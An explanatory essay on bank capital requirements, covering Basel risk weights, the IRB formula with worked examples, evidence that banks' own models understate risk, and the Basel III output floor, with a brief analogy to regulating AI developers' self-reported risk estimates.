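# Supervisory stress-test models and capital output floors in bank regulation, and whether a floor could work for AI risk figures

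## Why banks measure their own risk and supervisors check the result

Bank capital requirements set how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners rather than from depositors and other lenders. The amount depends on how risky the bank's loans and investments are. In many countries, large banks may measure that risk with their own models once a supervisor (the public authority that oversees them) has approved the models. Capital is an expensive way to fund a bank, and a bank that reports less risk needs less of it, so banks have a reason to report low figures. Since the financial crisis of 2007–09, supervisors have put a good deal of work into checking those figures.

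### What capital is for

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that the bank never has to pay back while it stays in business. It consists mainly of the money that shareholders paid for their shares and the profits that the bank has kept. Like deposits, capital is a source of money, and the bank has already lent it out or invested it along with the rest of its funding. Farag, Harland and Nixon therefore warn in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, that the common phrase "holding capital" is misleading, since it makes capital sound like cash in a vault.

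When loans go bad, a bank's capital absorbs the losses before its deposits do. Suppose a bank has lent £100, of which £95 came from depositors and £5 was capital from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay £3, the bank has £97 of assets left and still owes its depositors £95. The shareholders bear the loss, which reduces the bank's capital to £2, and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay £6, the bank is insolvent, because it has only £94 of assets and owes its depositors £95.

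Some losses are an ordinary cost of lending, and a bank can charge for them. Farag and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends £1 each to 100 people and expects five of them to default. Leaving aside its other costs, the bank breaks even on average if it charges each borrower slightly more than 5% interest. Capital is meant to cover losses beyond that average, which come when a recession hits, house prices fall and many borrowers default together. Capital rules depend on estimates of these losses, which are hard to predict because banks and supervisors seldom observe them and the next bad year may not resemble the last one.

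Without regulation, a bank would probably choose too little capital. Shareholders are paid last if the bank fails, so over the long run they expect a higher return than lenders do. Governments also insure deposits, lend to banks in emergencies and sometimes rescue them. Depositors and investors who count on that support have less reason to monitor the bank, and they lend to it at low interest rates even when it takes large risks. Taxpayers then bear part of the cost if it fails. Economists call this moral hazard, and a minimum capital requirement is the main remedy.

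Demanding too much capital from banks may restrict the credit available to households and companies. Supervisors do not try to prevent every bank failure, but they want each bank to have enough capital for the risks it takes, so somebody has to measure those risks.

### From loans to a capital ratio

The crudest measure of a bank's strength is the leverage ratio, the bank's capital divided by its total assets. It ignores differences in risk, so £1 million of government bonds counts the same as £1 million lent to a struggling property developer.

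A risk-based capital ratio corrects for this. The bank first works out its exposure to each borrower, which for a simple loan is the amount outstanding. It then multiplies each exposure by a risk weight, a percentage that is higher for riskier kinds of lending. The sum of the results is the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA), and its capital ratio is its capital divided by its RWA.

A loan with a risk weight of 50% counts half as much towards the capital requirement as a loan with a weight of 100%. The weight is not the share of the loan that the bank expects to lose. If the minimum ratio is 8%, the bank needs £8 of capital for a £100 loan weighted at 100%, and £4 for the same loan weighted at 50%.

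Regulators set separate ratios for different grades of capital. The strictest ratio counts only Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), which is essentially common shares and retained profits. Tier 1 capital is CET1 plus certain perpetual instruments that can absorb losses. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) put the Bank's benchmark for Tier 1 requirements across the British banking system at around 13% of RWA.

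A bank's capital ratio depends as much on the risk weights as on the capital. The table shows the ratio under two sets of weights for a hypothetical bank with £600 million of home mortgages, £400 million of loans to companies and £56 million of capital. The first set comes from the international rules of 1988, and the second is invented to represent what the bank's own model might produce.

| | Amount lent | 1988 weight | RWA | Bank's own weight | RWA |
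|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home mortgages | £600m | 50% | £300m | 20% | £120m |
| Company loans | £400m | 100% | £400m | 50% | £200m |
| Total | £1,000m | | £700m | | £320m |
| Capital | | | £56m | | £56m |
| Capital ratio | | | 8% | | 17.5% |

The bank only just meets an 8% minimum under the 1988 weights. Using its own weights more than doubles its capital ratio, but its loans are the same and it would still become insolvent if its losses passed £56 million.

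Under the second set of weights, the bank needs only £25.6 million of capital to meet the minimum, so it could pay the other £30.4 million to its shareholders. Or it could keep the full £56 million and expand its lending from £1 billion to nearly £2.2 billion of similar loans.

The lower weights may still be right. If the borrowers really are unusually reliable, the bank's own weights are the better measure and the 1988 weights tie up capital unnecessarily. To judge whether that is so, one has to know how the bank arrived at its weights, which the two ratios don't show.

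### Basel I: a few fixed weights

The 1988 weights came from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The central bank governors of ten leading economies set up the Committee at the end of 1974, after the German bank Bankhaus Herstatt failed. Its members are now 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. They agree on standards and commit to putting them into their national rules.

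During the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s, members of the Basel Committee worried that the largest international banks had too little capital and that the amount was falling. National rules differed widely, and a country that required less capital gave its own banks an advantage over foreign competitors. A common standard would stop governments from lowering their requirements to gain that advantage.

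The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), now known as Basel I, set a minimum capital ratio of 8%, which banks had to reach by the end of 1992. It used five risk weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. Cash and loans to the governments of developed countries generally carried a weight of zero, loans to banks in those countries 20%, and loans to private companies 100%. The Committee gave home mortgages a weight of 50% because they had a very low record of loss in most countries. It admitted that choosing the weights involved "some broad-brush judgements", but it preferred them to a plain leverage ratio, partly because a plain ratio requires as much capital for safe assets as for risky ones and so deters banks from owning safe ones.

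Supervisors now call this method the standardised approach. The rulebook fixes the weights, and the bank looks up which one applies. Later versions have many more categories and use more facts about each loan, such as an external credit rating or the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house. Two banks with the same loan should still arrive at the same weight, and an outsider can check it.

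Basel I spread to more than 100 countries, but its simplicity soon caused problems. Every company loan had the same risk weight, whether the borrower was a profitable multinational or a firm close to bankruptcy. Weaker firms pay higher interest rates, so a bank could earn more on the same capital by lending to riskier companies. In the speech *The capital adequacy of banks*, Bailey (2014), then head of Britain's bank supervisor, called the simplicity of Basel I both its strength and its weakness. He recalled meetings in the late 1980s and early 1990s where bankers began by saying that they had filled in the official form faithfully and that it bore no resemblance to how they managed risk. Banks kept one set of figures for the supervisor and another for themselves, and the supervisor saw little of the second.

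### Basel II: the bank supplies the estimates

The obvious fix was to use the figures that banks trusted. In 1996 the Committee allowed banks to use internal models, meaning their own statistical methods, to measure the risk of losses from changing market prices. In 2004 it extended this approach to lending, the main business of most banks.

The Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2004) let banks either stay with an updated standardised approach or ask their supervisor for permission to use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. A bank on the IRB approach uses its own records to estimate the main components of credit risk, including the probability of default, which is the chance that a borrower fails to pay within a year. In the more advanced version, the bank may also estimate the loss given default, which is the share of the loan it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

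The Committee let banks calculate only part of the requirement for loans. The bank supplies the estimates, and the Committee's formula turns them into a risk weight. The estimates still largely determine the weight, so a bank that assigns a borrower a lower probability of default gets a lower weight for that loan.

Two arguments persuaded the Committee. First, banks' own risk estimates could be more accurate, because a bank that has lent to thousands of small firms for decades knows things about them that no table of weights can contain. If capital followed risk more closely, banks would also gain less by picking the riskiest loans in each category. Second, many banks had patchy data and weak systems for judging risk, and the Committee wanted to reward them for investing in better ones. *G10 central bank governors and heads of supervision endorse the publication* (2004), a press release from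 the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, described "explicit incentives in the form of lower capital requirements" for banks that adopted fuller and more accurate measures of risk.

Under Basel II, banks that built good models and opened them to inspection would need less capital. The Basel Committee still wanted total required capital across the banking system to stay roughly level, and it was ready to multiply the IRB results by a common factor to achieve this. In 2004, its best estimate of that factor was 1.06.

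The bargain survives in much of the world, with restrictions. Banks supervised by the European Central Bank (ECB) may still calculate their RWA with internal models if the ECB gives permission. The United States may soon leave the bargain. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) describes an American proposal of March 2026 that would remove internal models from the capital rules for lending at the largest banks and keep them mainly for market risk.

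### The conflict of interest

Basel II let banks measure their own risk, even though they benefit from a low figure. *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* (Haldane, 2013), a paper by the Bank of England's director for financial stability, compared banks that use their own models to teachers "marking their own exams". Supervisors still had to approve each model, but Haldane thought the system was essentially self-regulatory after that. This was hard to avoid because a large bank that had applied five risk weights under Basel I might now calculate hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions.

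A bank's risk figures can come out low even when the bank is honest. Building a model involves dozens of choices on which competent people disagree, such as how many years of past defaults to use. Haldane reported that the rules for loans set a minimum of between five and seven years. A bank whose data begin just after a recession will find fewer defaults than one whose data begin just before it, and both may have followed the rules. If a bank's staff lean towards the option that gives a lower figure whenever a choice is close, the total will come out low even though each decision was defensible, and a supervisor who reviews the choices one at a time may find nothing to object to.

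A bank also has good reason to want accurate figures for its own decisions, because if it misjudges its borrowers it will make bad loans and lose its shareholders' money. The designers of Basel II hoped to use that motive by bringing the supervisor's figure closer to the one that managers used. But the bankers Bailey used to meet had already shown that a bank can run its business on one set of figures and report another, so a bank that wants accurate figures for itself may still want to show its supervisor more flattering ones.

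A bank can also misjudge its risk by honest mistake. Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the US central bank, said in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2014) that letting each bank generate its own risk weights creates risks of "gaming, mistake, and monitoring difficulty". A supervisor who sees a surprisingly low number often cannot tell whether the bank understated its risk on purpose, made an error or made safer loans.

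Supervisors have two main ways to limit the damage without first answering that question. They can make their own estimate, as the Federal Reserve does in its annual stress tests, which project each large bank's losses in a hypothetical recession without relying on the bank's own loss estimates. They can also set a floor, which limits how far the modelled figure can lower the requirement. The Basel Committee's *Capital floors* (2014) proposed basing one on the standardised approach, and the version the Committee adopted in 2017 stops a bank's total RWA from falling below 72.5% of the standardised amount.

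Companies that develop advanced AI systems are in a similar position to banks. A developer may estimate how likely its new model is to help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, or to cause harm that nobody asked for. The developer chooses the tests and assumptions, knows far more about the model than any outsider, and profits from a low estimate, which makes the model easier to release. A regulator might be able to put a floor under that estimate or produce its own, but it would have less to start from than bank supervisors, who have losses measured in money and long records of defaults.

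## How banks' own models set capital, and whether they understate risk

Small changes in the estimates that a bank puts into the IRB formula can greatly reduce the capital it has to hold. Researchers and supervisors have studied since the financial crisis whether banks' estimates run low for that reason, and they now have fairly good evidence on the question.

### From a default probability to a risk weight

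Suppose a bank lends £100 million to a large company and puts the probability of default (PD) at 1% and the loss given default (LGD) at 45%. Over many loans like this one, it would lose 1% × 45% = 0.45% of the amount lent in an average year. Interest income and provisions, which are sums set aside for bad loans, should cover this expected loss. Capital is for larger losses, so the formula has to convert the default rate of an average year into that of a terrible one.

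*An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the Committee's method, which starts from a model by the economist Robert Merton. In that model, a company defaults when its assets fall so far in value that it cannot pay its debts. If changes in asset values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the size of that fall can be calculated from the PD. A normal variable drops more than 2.33 standard deviations below its average 1% of the time, so the default threshold for a borrower with a PD of 1% is −2.33. For a PD of 0.5%, it is −2.58.

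Companies also have something in common, which is the state of the economy. The Committee split the change in each company's assets into a part that all borrowers share and a part peculiar to the company. The correlation, R, fixes the size of the shared part, and the higher it is, the more borrowers default together. Supervisors estimated R from default records in the G10 countries, and a bank cannot alter it. It falls from 24% for the safest companies to 12% for the riskiest, because weak companies more often fail for reasons of their own. To a very close approximation,

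R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD)

which gives 19.3% at a PD of 1%. Companies with annual sales below €50 million get a lower correlation and so a lower risk weight.

The Committee then chose how bad the bad year should be. It set the shared factor at its 99.9% quantile, 3.09 standard deviations worse than average, a level that the economy should pass once in a thousand years. It conceded that this might seem rather high, and one of its reasons was to leave room for errors in the banks' own estimates. The default rate in that year is

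N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

where G converts a probability into a number of standard deviations and N converts it back. For the example loan, the expression in square brackets is (−2.33 + 0.44 × 3.09) / 0.90, or about −1.08, and N(−1.08) is 14%. Of a hundred borrowers like this one, one defaults in an average year and fourteen do in the bad year.

With a loss given default (LGD) of 45%, the bank loses about 6.3% of what it lent to these borrowers. Subtracting the expected loss of 0.45% leaves 5.9% for capital to cover.

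The last step adjusts for maturity. A borrower's credit has more time to deteriorate over a long loan, and a safe borrower has further to fall than a weak one. The Committee therefore multiplied the result by

(1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), with b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

where M is the maturity in years. The factor is exactly 1 for a one-year loan. At 2.5 years and a PD of 1% it is 1.26, which brings the capital requirement to 7.39% of the loan. Dividing by the 8% minimum ratio turns that into a risk weight of 92.3%.

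The table shows the same calculation for a PD of 0.5%. The risk weights in its last row match those in the Committee's table, *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019).

| | PD 1% | PD 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in the bad year, at 45% LGD | 6.31% | 4.40% |
| After subtracting expected loss | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| Maturity factor at 2.5 years | 1.26 | 1.33 |
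| Capital requirement | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |

Halving the PD cuts the capital required for the £100 million loan by about a quarter, from £7.39 million to £5.57 million. The percentage saving is larger for safer borrowers. Lowering a PD from 0.10% to 0.05% means expecting one fewer default among 2,000 borrowers, but it cuts the risk weight by a third, from 29.65% to 19.65%. The same 0.05-point cut to a PD of 1% lowers the risk weight by less than two percentage points. A bank that wanted to save capital would therefore gain most by slightly understating the PDs of its safest borrowers. Those estimates also take the longest to disprove, because so few of these borrowers default.

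The capital requirement is proportional to LGD, so cutting LGD from 45% to 40% lowers the requirement by a ninth at any PD. The current version of the table, in the Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, uses an LGD of 40% for large companies, which lowers the two risk weights in the example to 82.06% and 61.88%. The Committee also now requires banks to use a PD of at least 0.05% for every borrower except governments, and it no longer lets them supply their own LGD for companies with annual revenue above €500 million, as Arnal and Lannoo point out.

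The formula would be inexact even with perfect estimates. The Committee wanted the capital for a loan to depend on that loan alone, because most banks and supervisors could not have managed anything more complicated. A bank that lends only to shipping companies therefore gets the same weights as one that lends across the whole economy, and its supervisor is supposed to notice the concentration and deal with it separately.

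### Where a lower estimate can come from

Banks estimate probabilities of default (PDs) from past defaults, and a modeller has to decide which defaults to use and how to average them. Between 2016 and 2021 the ECB inspected the internal models of the large euro-area banks in a project called TRIM. Its report, *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), uses invented figures to illustrate several practices that inspectors found.

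A bank can understate its risk by the way it averages default rates. Suppose its portfolio grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years, while its annual default rate falls from 5% to 2.3%. The rules call for the average of the seven annual rates, which is 3.1%. Some banks instead divided total defaults over the period by total borrowers, which here gives 2.7%. This method gives more weight to years with more borrowers, so it produces a lower estimate for a bank that expands in good times, when defaults are low.

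The choice of years matters more. In another of the ECB's examples, the default rate averages 1.6% over 2005–17 but 0.8% over 2013–17, which leaves out the crisis. With the same LGD and maturity as before, using the shorter period lowers the risk weight from about 108% to 85% and the required capital by a fifth. Five years of data met the legal minimum. But the ECB objected that the years also had to include a fair share of bad ones, and deciding what share is fair takes judgement.

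Inspectors also found that some banks calculated default rates using customers who had neither a loan nor a credit line. Such customers seldom default, so including them lowers the rate for everybody.

Loss given default (LGD) depends heavily on the interest rate a bank uses to discount money it recovers years after a default. If a bank recovers 35 of the 100 it was owed, in instalments over the second to fourth years, its LGD is 69.5% at a discount rate of 5.5% and 66.7% at 2%. Using the lower rate reduces the required capital by 4%. Some banks had also made no adjustment for recessions, when the property and equipment securing a loan sell for less.

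Some of the errors arose because national supervisors had interpreted the same rules differently before the ECB took over. In these examples, a single technical choice changes capital by between a few per cent and a fifth.

### Different banks, same borrower

A bank can have a low average risk weight without understating its risk. Its borrowers may be safer, or it may lose less on bad mortgages because courts in its country let it repossess houses quickly. Accounting rules also differ on when a bank must write off part of a loan, which changes the exposure it multiplies by the risk weight. Banks have argued this for years, and much of it is right. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared more than 100 major banks and found that differences in the mix of assets explained most of the variation in their average risk weights.

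To examine the rest, the Committee asked 32 large international banks to estimate risk for the same governments, banks and companies, so that differences in their assets could not explain differences in their estimates. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. The Committee then calculated how this disagreement would affect capital ratios if every bank started at 10%. According to Arnal and Lannoo, 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one percentage point of that benchmark, while the outliers' ratios fell as low as 8% or rose as high as 12%.

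Two points is a large difference, and ten of 32 banks is a substantial share. But there were outliers in both directions, and the exercise could not show which banks were right. The banks agreed most on companies and least on governments, which hardly ever default, and even honest modellers will disagree when they have almost no defaults to learn from.

The Committee's later study of lending to households and small firms found a much wider spread. Average risk weights ran from 5% to 80% for home mortgages and from 11% to 82% for credit cards and similar revolving credit. These figures are weaker evidence for reform than the narrower ones from 2013, because each bank was reporting on its own customers. Some of the spread must come from real differences in risk, such as those between small mortgages on expensive houses and large mortgages on cheap ones.

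Syndicated loans offer a cleaner test because several banks share one loan to one company, and each must estimate the company's PD. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) studied such loans at nine large US banks. They found that PDs differed substantially from bank to bank, but only a few of the nine banks set them systematically higher or lower than the others. That looks more like noise than a common effort to lower capital requirements. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues also use figures that banks report to the Federal Reserve. They trace part of the disagreement to differences between credit models, but find that incentives and private information contribute as well.

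Disagreement between banks' risk estimates counts against them only when it follows their need for capital. Plosser and Santos (2018) found this pattern in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*. Within the same syndicate, banks with less capital reported lower risk. The result held after they adjusted for each bank's usual level of optimism. A bank's estimates fell relative to its partners' when its own capital was short, so the pattern does not come from a few lenders that always report low PDs. The effect was stronger for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, which suggests that they contained less information about the borrower.

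An earlier version of the study, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, estimated that the difference in PD across a whole portfolio was up to one percentage point. Based on the Committee's table, a bank that reports a PD of 1% where its partners report 2% has a risk weight of 92% instead of 115%.

In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014) followed 115 banks in 21 countries and found that average risk weights fell after supervisors allowed banks to use their own models. The fall was steepest at weakly capitalised banks and in countries with weak supervision. Better measurement would not explain that pattern, although it could explain a fall in itself, because Basel II rewarded it with lower capital requirements.

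### Estimates against defaults

Comparing banks' risk estimates shows which banks' estimates are lower than others', but checking whether an estimate is too low requires waiting to see how many loans default. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) makes this check for German company loans between 2008 and 2012 and is the most thorough study of the question.

They used the way Germany introduced Basel II. From 2007, banks adopting the IRB approach moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the model for each. For several years, a bank could have some loans whose capital depended on its PDs and others for which the rules still fixed the risk weight. It had to report PDs for both, because supervisors wanted to see a model in use before they approved it. Of the 1,603 banks in the German central bank's register of loans above €1.5 million,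 45 were making this transition.

Behn and colleagues compared loans to companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, where one loan was already on the IRB approach and the other had yet to move to it. Both banks had to estimate the probability that the company would default within a year (the PD). The PD was 22 to 29% lower for the loan on the IRB approach, where it counted towards capital. For a borrower with the median PD of 0.38%, correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

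Loans on the IRB approach had lower PDs but defaulted more often. Their average PD was 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted each year. Loans still waiting to move to the approach had an average PD of 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted. A recession alone would not produce this pattern. PDs describe an average year, so they should be too low in a recession, but the same banks' other loans went through the same recession and their PDs were not too low. The gap between the two groups narrowed from 1.6 percentage points in 2008 to 1.0 in 2012, but had not closed even then, well into the German recovery.

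If banks were understating PDs to save capital, they should have done so most where a lower PD reduces required capital most. In one of its tests, the paper sorts some 238,000 observations of IRB loans into four equal groups by reported PD. In the safest group, where required capital rises fastest with PD, banks reported an average PD of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted, nearly nine times the reported rate. In the riskiest group, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the reported one. Some of this contrast is a statistical artefact. The lowest values in any set of imperfect estimates include too many that are low by chance, so the safest group would look understated even if no bank had deliberately lowered its estimates. By the same reasoning, the riskiest group should look overstated, but its default rate was still higher than banks had reported.

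Banks with lower capital ratios also reported lower PDs than other IRB banks did for the same company in the same year. The understatement disappeared among banks with the highest capital ratios, above 16.7%. Larger banks understated PDs less than smaller ones, even though they can afford more modelling experts. The authors suspect that large banks had easier ways to save capital elsewhere.

Behn and colleagues calculate that if the banks had used actual default rates instead of their own estimates of default probability, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. This figure is rough and probably high, because it treats five years that included a deep recession as typical. The comparison between two banks lending to the same company is much more reliable, and its result is smaller.

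### Did the banks know?

Banks seem to have charged interest for risk they had not reported. IRB loans carried an average rate of 8.8%, against 7.9% for other loans, and the difference remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company. However, they had to work out the rates from repayment patterns and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

What economists call the winner's curse could make reported PDs too low without any cheating, but it fits only part of the evidence. If every bank's model makes random errors, the bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will offer it the best terms and get the business. Each bank then ends up with customers whose risk its own model understates. This fits the finding that PDs on existing loans did not drop when their portfolio moved to the IRB approach, and that the problem was in new loans.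 By 2009, PDs on loans from the first year after the reform had understated defaults by 0.8 percentage points more than PDs on loans from the year before it. But a bank that won customers through optimism should have charged them low interest rates, and these banks charged high ones.

New loans also leave more room for discretion than existing ones. A probability-of-default (PD) model for companies relies mostly on their accounts, but it can include judgements about the quality of the management or the strength of competitors. A bank can leave out an unfavourable impression of a new customer without changing the approved model. The supervisor would notice, however, if the bank lowered the PDs of hundreds of existing customers on the day their portfolio moved.

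Another defence is that supervisors made banks stick to approved models, which kept them from correcting estimates they knew were out of date. If so, banks with more freedom should have reported more accurate figures. Behn and colleagues compared banks that estimated only PDs with those on the advanced version of the approach, which also estimated LGDs. The second group had lower risk weights and higher losses. The differences were sizeable but not statistically reliable after controlling for banks and borrowers, so this evidence is weaker than the rest of the study's.

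The authors do not allege fraud. They think that banks took full advantage of the discretion the rules gave them. The reason matters little to a depositor, because the bank is short of capital either way. After the reform, banks that adopted the IRB approach also increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. They increased it most to companies with low PDs, where the understatement was worst.

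Together, the studies of shared borrowers address the objection that banks' portfolios differ. Neither law nor accounting can explain why two German banks' disagreement about the risk of the same German company depends on whether the estimate affects their capital. It is less certain how widely this result applies. The German evidence covers large company loans in the first years of a new system, and nobody can repeat the test on household mortgages, because two banks rarely lend to the same household against the same house.

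### Trading risk and JPMorgan's new model

Understatement is easier to spot in trading, where results arrive daily. A bank's model produces a value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that its portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in a hundred. If losses exceed the VaR much more often than that, the model understates risk. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that such excess losses were more frequent in the quarter after a bank's capital had fallen. Behn and colleagues cite the study as confirming their own result in a different setting.

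The best-known case is JPMorgan's. In January 2012 its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, changed the VaR model for a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers get into financial trouble. The unit had been over its risk limits, and the new model cut its reported VaR by about half. The portfolio went on to lose more than $6 billion. JPMorgan's own inquiry found, among other faults, that a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made prices look steadier than they were.

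That was a mistake, and there is no need to assume anyone mistyped the formula on purpose. But the unit wanted a lower VaR, and people check welcome results less carefully than unwelcome ones. If the error had doubled the VaR, somebody would probably have found it within days.

Because these models can understate risk, supervisors have long multiplied the VaR figure by at least three. During TRIM, the ECB reset the multiplier for 30 banks based on the number and severity of the faults in their models, and the average addition was 0.63.

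### Inspecting models one by one

Closer inspection is the natural remedy for bad models, and a more thorough attempt than TRIM is unlikely. Inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them high-severity. For models covering households and small firms, they found at least one serious fault in the PD estimates in 67% of investigations, and in the LGD estimates in 95% of the investigations that covered LGD.

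The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, but with corrections. It issued or prepared 253 binding decisions, and 74% of them restricted a model or required a more cautious figure until the bank fixed the model. These decisions and the model changes the ECB approved during its review raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the total under the reviewed models. The average bank's CET1 ratio fell by 0.71 percentage points. The ECB explained in a press release that the banks had held more risk than they previously estimated.

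The 12% increase is good evidence that the models needed correcting upwards, but it doesn't measure how much of the error was self-serving. If the faults had been random, some corrections would have cut requirements and others would have raised them, leaving the total closer to zero. However, the total was bound to be skewed upwards, because the ECB acted at once wherever a fault made capital too low and had less reason to hurry where a fault made it too high. Inspectors did look for PDs that were too low against observed default rates, but some of their other findings arose because the rules had been unclear.

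TRIM also showed a limit on what inspectors can demand. The ECB could tell a bank to change its method where a rule prescribed one, as it does for calculating a default rate. But when the rules left the bank to design its own approach, the ECB more often asked for better documentation and a fuller justification. A bank can therefore use the same discretion to report a low figure and to defend it. An inspector reviewing a single model also has few defaults to check it against. Behn and colleagues could see a pattern because they had 45 banks' loans in one dataset, along with interest rates that supervisors did not collect.

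For the worst models, the ECB set a floor on the LGD estimate instead of trying to repair it in the short run. Most of these models covered loans to large companies and financial institutions, which default so rarely that some banks had no reliable basis for estimating an LGD. These banks had to use at least the standard LGD from the rulebook, and in a few cases their risk-weighted assets had to be at least as high as under the standardised approach. Banks could keep their models, but the models could no longer bring the requirement below that level. The ECB calculated that its measures made LGDs considerably more alike across banks, as one would expect when many banks use the same minimum.

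Material differences between banks remained after five years of inspections. Arnal and Lannoo consider this the main argument for the output floor, which sets one limit for each bank as a whole.

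## How the Basel III output floor works

The output floor limits how much a large bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. It applies to the bank's total risk-weighted assets, so a supervisor can enforce it without finding a fault in any particular model.

### Two totals

A bank that uses internal models has to work out its RWA twice. The first total comes from the methods its supervisor has approved, which usually means models for some assets and the standardised approach for the rest. The second comes from standardised methods alone. The bank then calculates its capital ratios with

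RWA = max(RWA from approved methods, 72.5% × RWA from standardised methods)

The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* bars five kinds of internal model from the standardised total used to set the floor, including the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach for loans and the models for market risk. It also bars their indirect use, because some standardised rules refer to modelled figures.

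The Committee illustrates the rule with a bank whose RWA are 76 under its approved methods and 140 under standardised ones. Operational risk in the table is the risk of loss from events such as fraud and computer failures. Basel III has only a standardised method for it, so it adds 12 to both totals.

| | Approved methods | Standardised methods | 72.5% of standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, class A | 45 | 80 | 58.0 |
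| Loans, class B | 5 | 32 | 23.2 |
| Loans, class C (not modelled) | 12 | 12 | 8.7 |
| Market risk | 2 | 4 | 2.9 |
| Operational risk (not modelled) | 12 | 12 | 8.7 |
| Total | 76 | 140 | 101.5 |

Since 101.5 is more than 76, the bank has to use 101.5. Arnal and Lannoo calculate that, at an 8% requirement, the bank needs capital of 8.12 instead of 6.08. That is a third more, but still well below the 11.2 it would need without any models. If the bank had capital of 8, its ratio would be 10.5% without the floor and 7.9% with it.

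The floor binds whenever the bank's own total is less than 72.5% of the standardised total. According to the Bundesbank's *Basel III reform*, models can reduce a bank's requirement by at most 27.5% from the standardised level. The reduction on the modelled assets alone can be larger. In the example, class C loans and operational risk count for 24 in the bank's own total but only 17.4 in the floor, which allows lower figures for the modelled items. The bank could report as little as 77.5 for those items, about two-thirds of their standardised 116, without the floor having any effect.

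Banks must also publish their standardised RWA under the agreement announced in the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017). Investors can then compare banks, even those above the floor, on a common scale.

### What one more loan costs

Suppose the bank in the example lends another 10 to a company. Its model gives the loan a risk weight of 20%, and the standardised weight is 100%. Without the floor, the loan would add 2 to the bank's RWA. When the floor binds, the loan adds 72.5% of its standardised RWA of 10, or 7.25, and the capital required for it at 8% rises from 0.16 to 0.58.

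When the floor binds, the bank's own estimate no longer affects its capital requirement. The loan would add 7.25 whether the model gave it a weight of 20% or 70%, so the bank gains nothing by understating the risk. A better model wouldn't reduce its capital requirement either. *The Collins flaw*, a Risk.net commentary on a similar American rule, asked why banks would keep spending time and money on refining their models once the capital benefit had gone. Banks still need accurate figures for their own lending, but the designers of Basel II had wanted lower capital requirements to reward that work, and a binding floor removes that reward.

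The floor also changes which loans are worth making. The bank could sell the loan with a modelled weight of 20% and lend the same 10 to a weaker company with a modelled weight of 90%. If the standardised weight is 100% for both, the bank's capital requirement does not change, and the weaker company pays more interest. The bank could keep making such swaps until its modelled total reached 101.5. Basel I had the same problem, although the larger number of categories now leaves fewer swaps of this kind.

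The floor can reverse the ranking of two loans by how much they add to RWA. Suppose another loan of 10 has a modelled weight of 60% and a standardised weight of 40%. When the floor does not bind, the first loan adds 2 to RWA and the second adds 6. When it binds, they add 7.25 and 2.9. The bank then has a reason to prefer loans with low standardised weights, even where they are riskier according to its own records.

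A binding floor also reduces the extra capital a bank needs when its models are corrected. If a supervisor made this bank raise its modelled total by 12%, the increase from TRIM across the models reviewed, the total would go from 76 to about 85 and the bank would need no more capital than before.

A bank above the floor still has the full incentive to report low risk-weighted assets (RWA) until they reach 72.5% of the standardised amount. If its correctly measured RWA would be 95% of that amount, it can understate them by almost a quarter before the floor stops it. An honest bank with very safe loans, whose correct figure is 50%, has to hold 45% more capital than its risk warrants. The floor limits how far a bank's figure can fall below the standardised amount, but that gap is only a rough guide to how far the figure is from the correct one.

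### One floor or several

The Committee could have set a separate floor for each type of risk. In the example, that would mean using 89.9 for loans, 2.9 for market risk and the full 12 for operational risk, for a total of 104.8. Separate floors for each class of loan would bring the total to 108.1. Finer divisions raise the requirement because a high figure in one category can no longer offset a low one in another.

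*Basel opts for aggregate bank capital output floor* reported that William Coen, the Committee's secretary-general, had confirmed there would be a single floor on the total before negotiators settled the percentage. A single floor gives banks more freedom than separate floors would, because a bank with an excellent mortgage model can use it in full if its other assets keep the total high enough. But a single floor can also hide a bad model. Class B in the example has a modelled figure of 5 against a standardised 32, by far the deepest discount in the table and the one a supervisor would most want to investigate. If the bank's other figures were closer to the standardised ones, the floor would not affect it.

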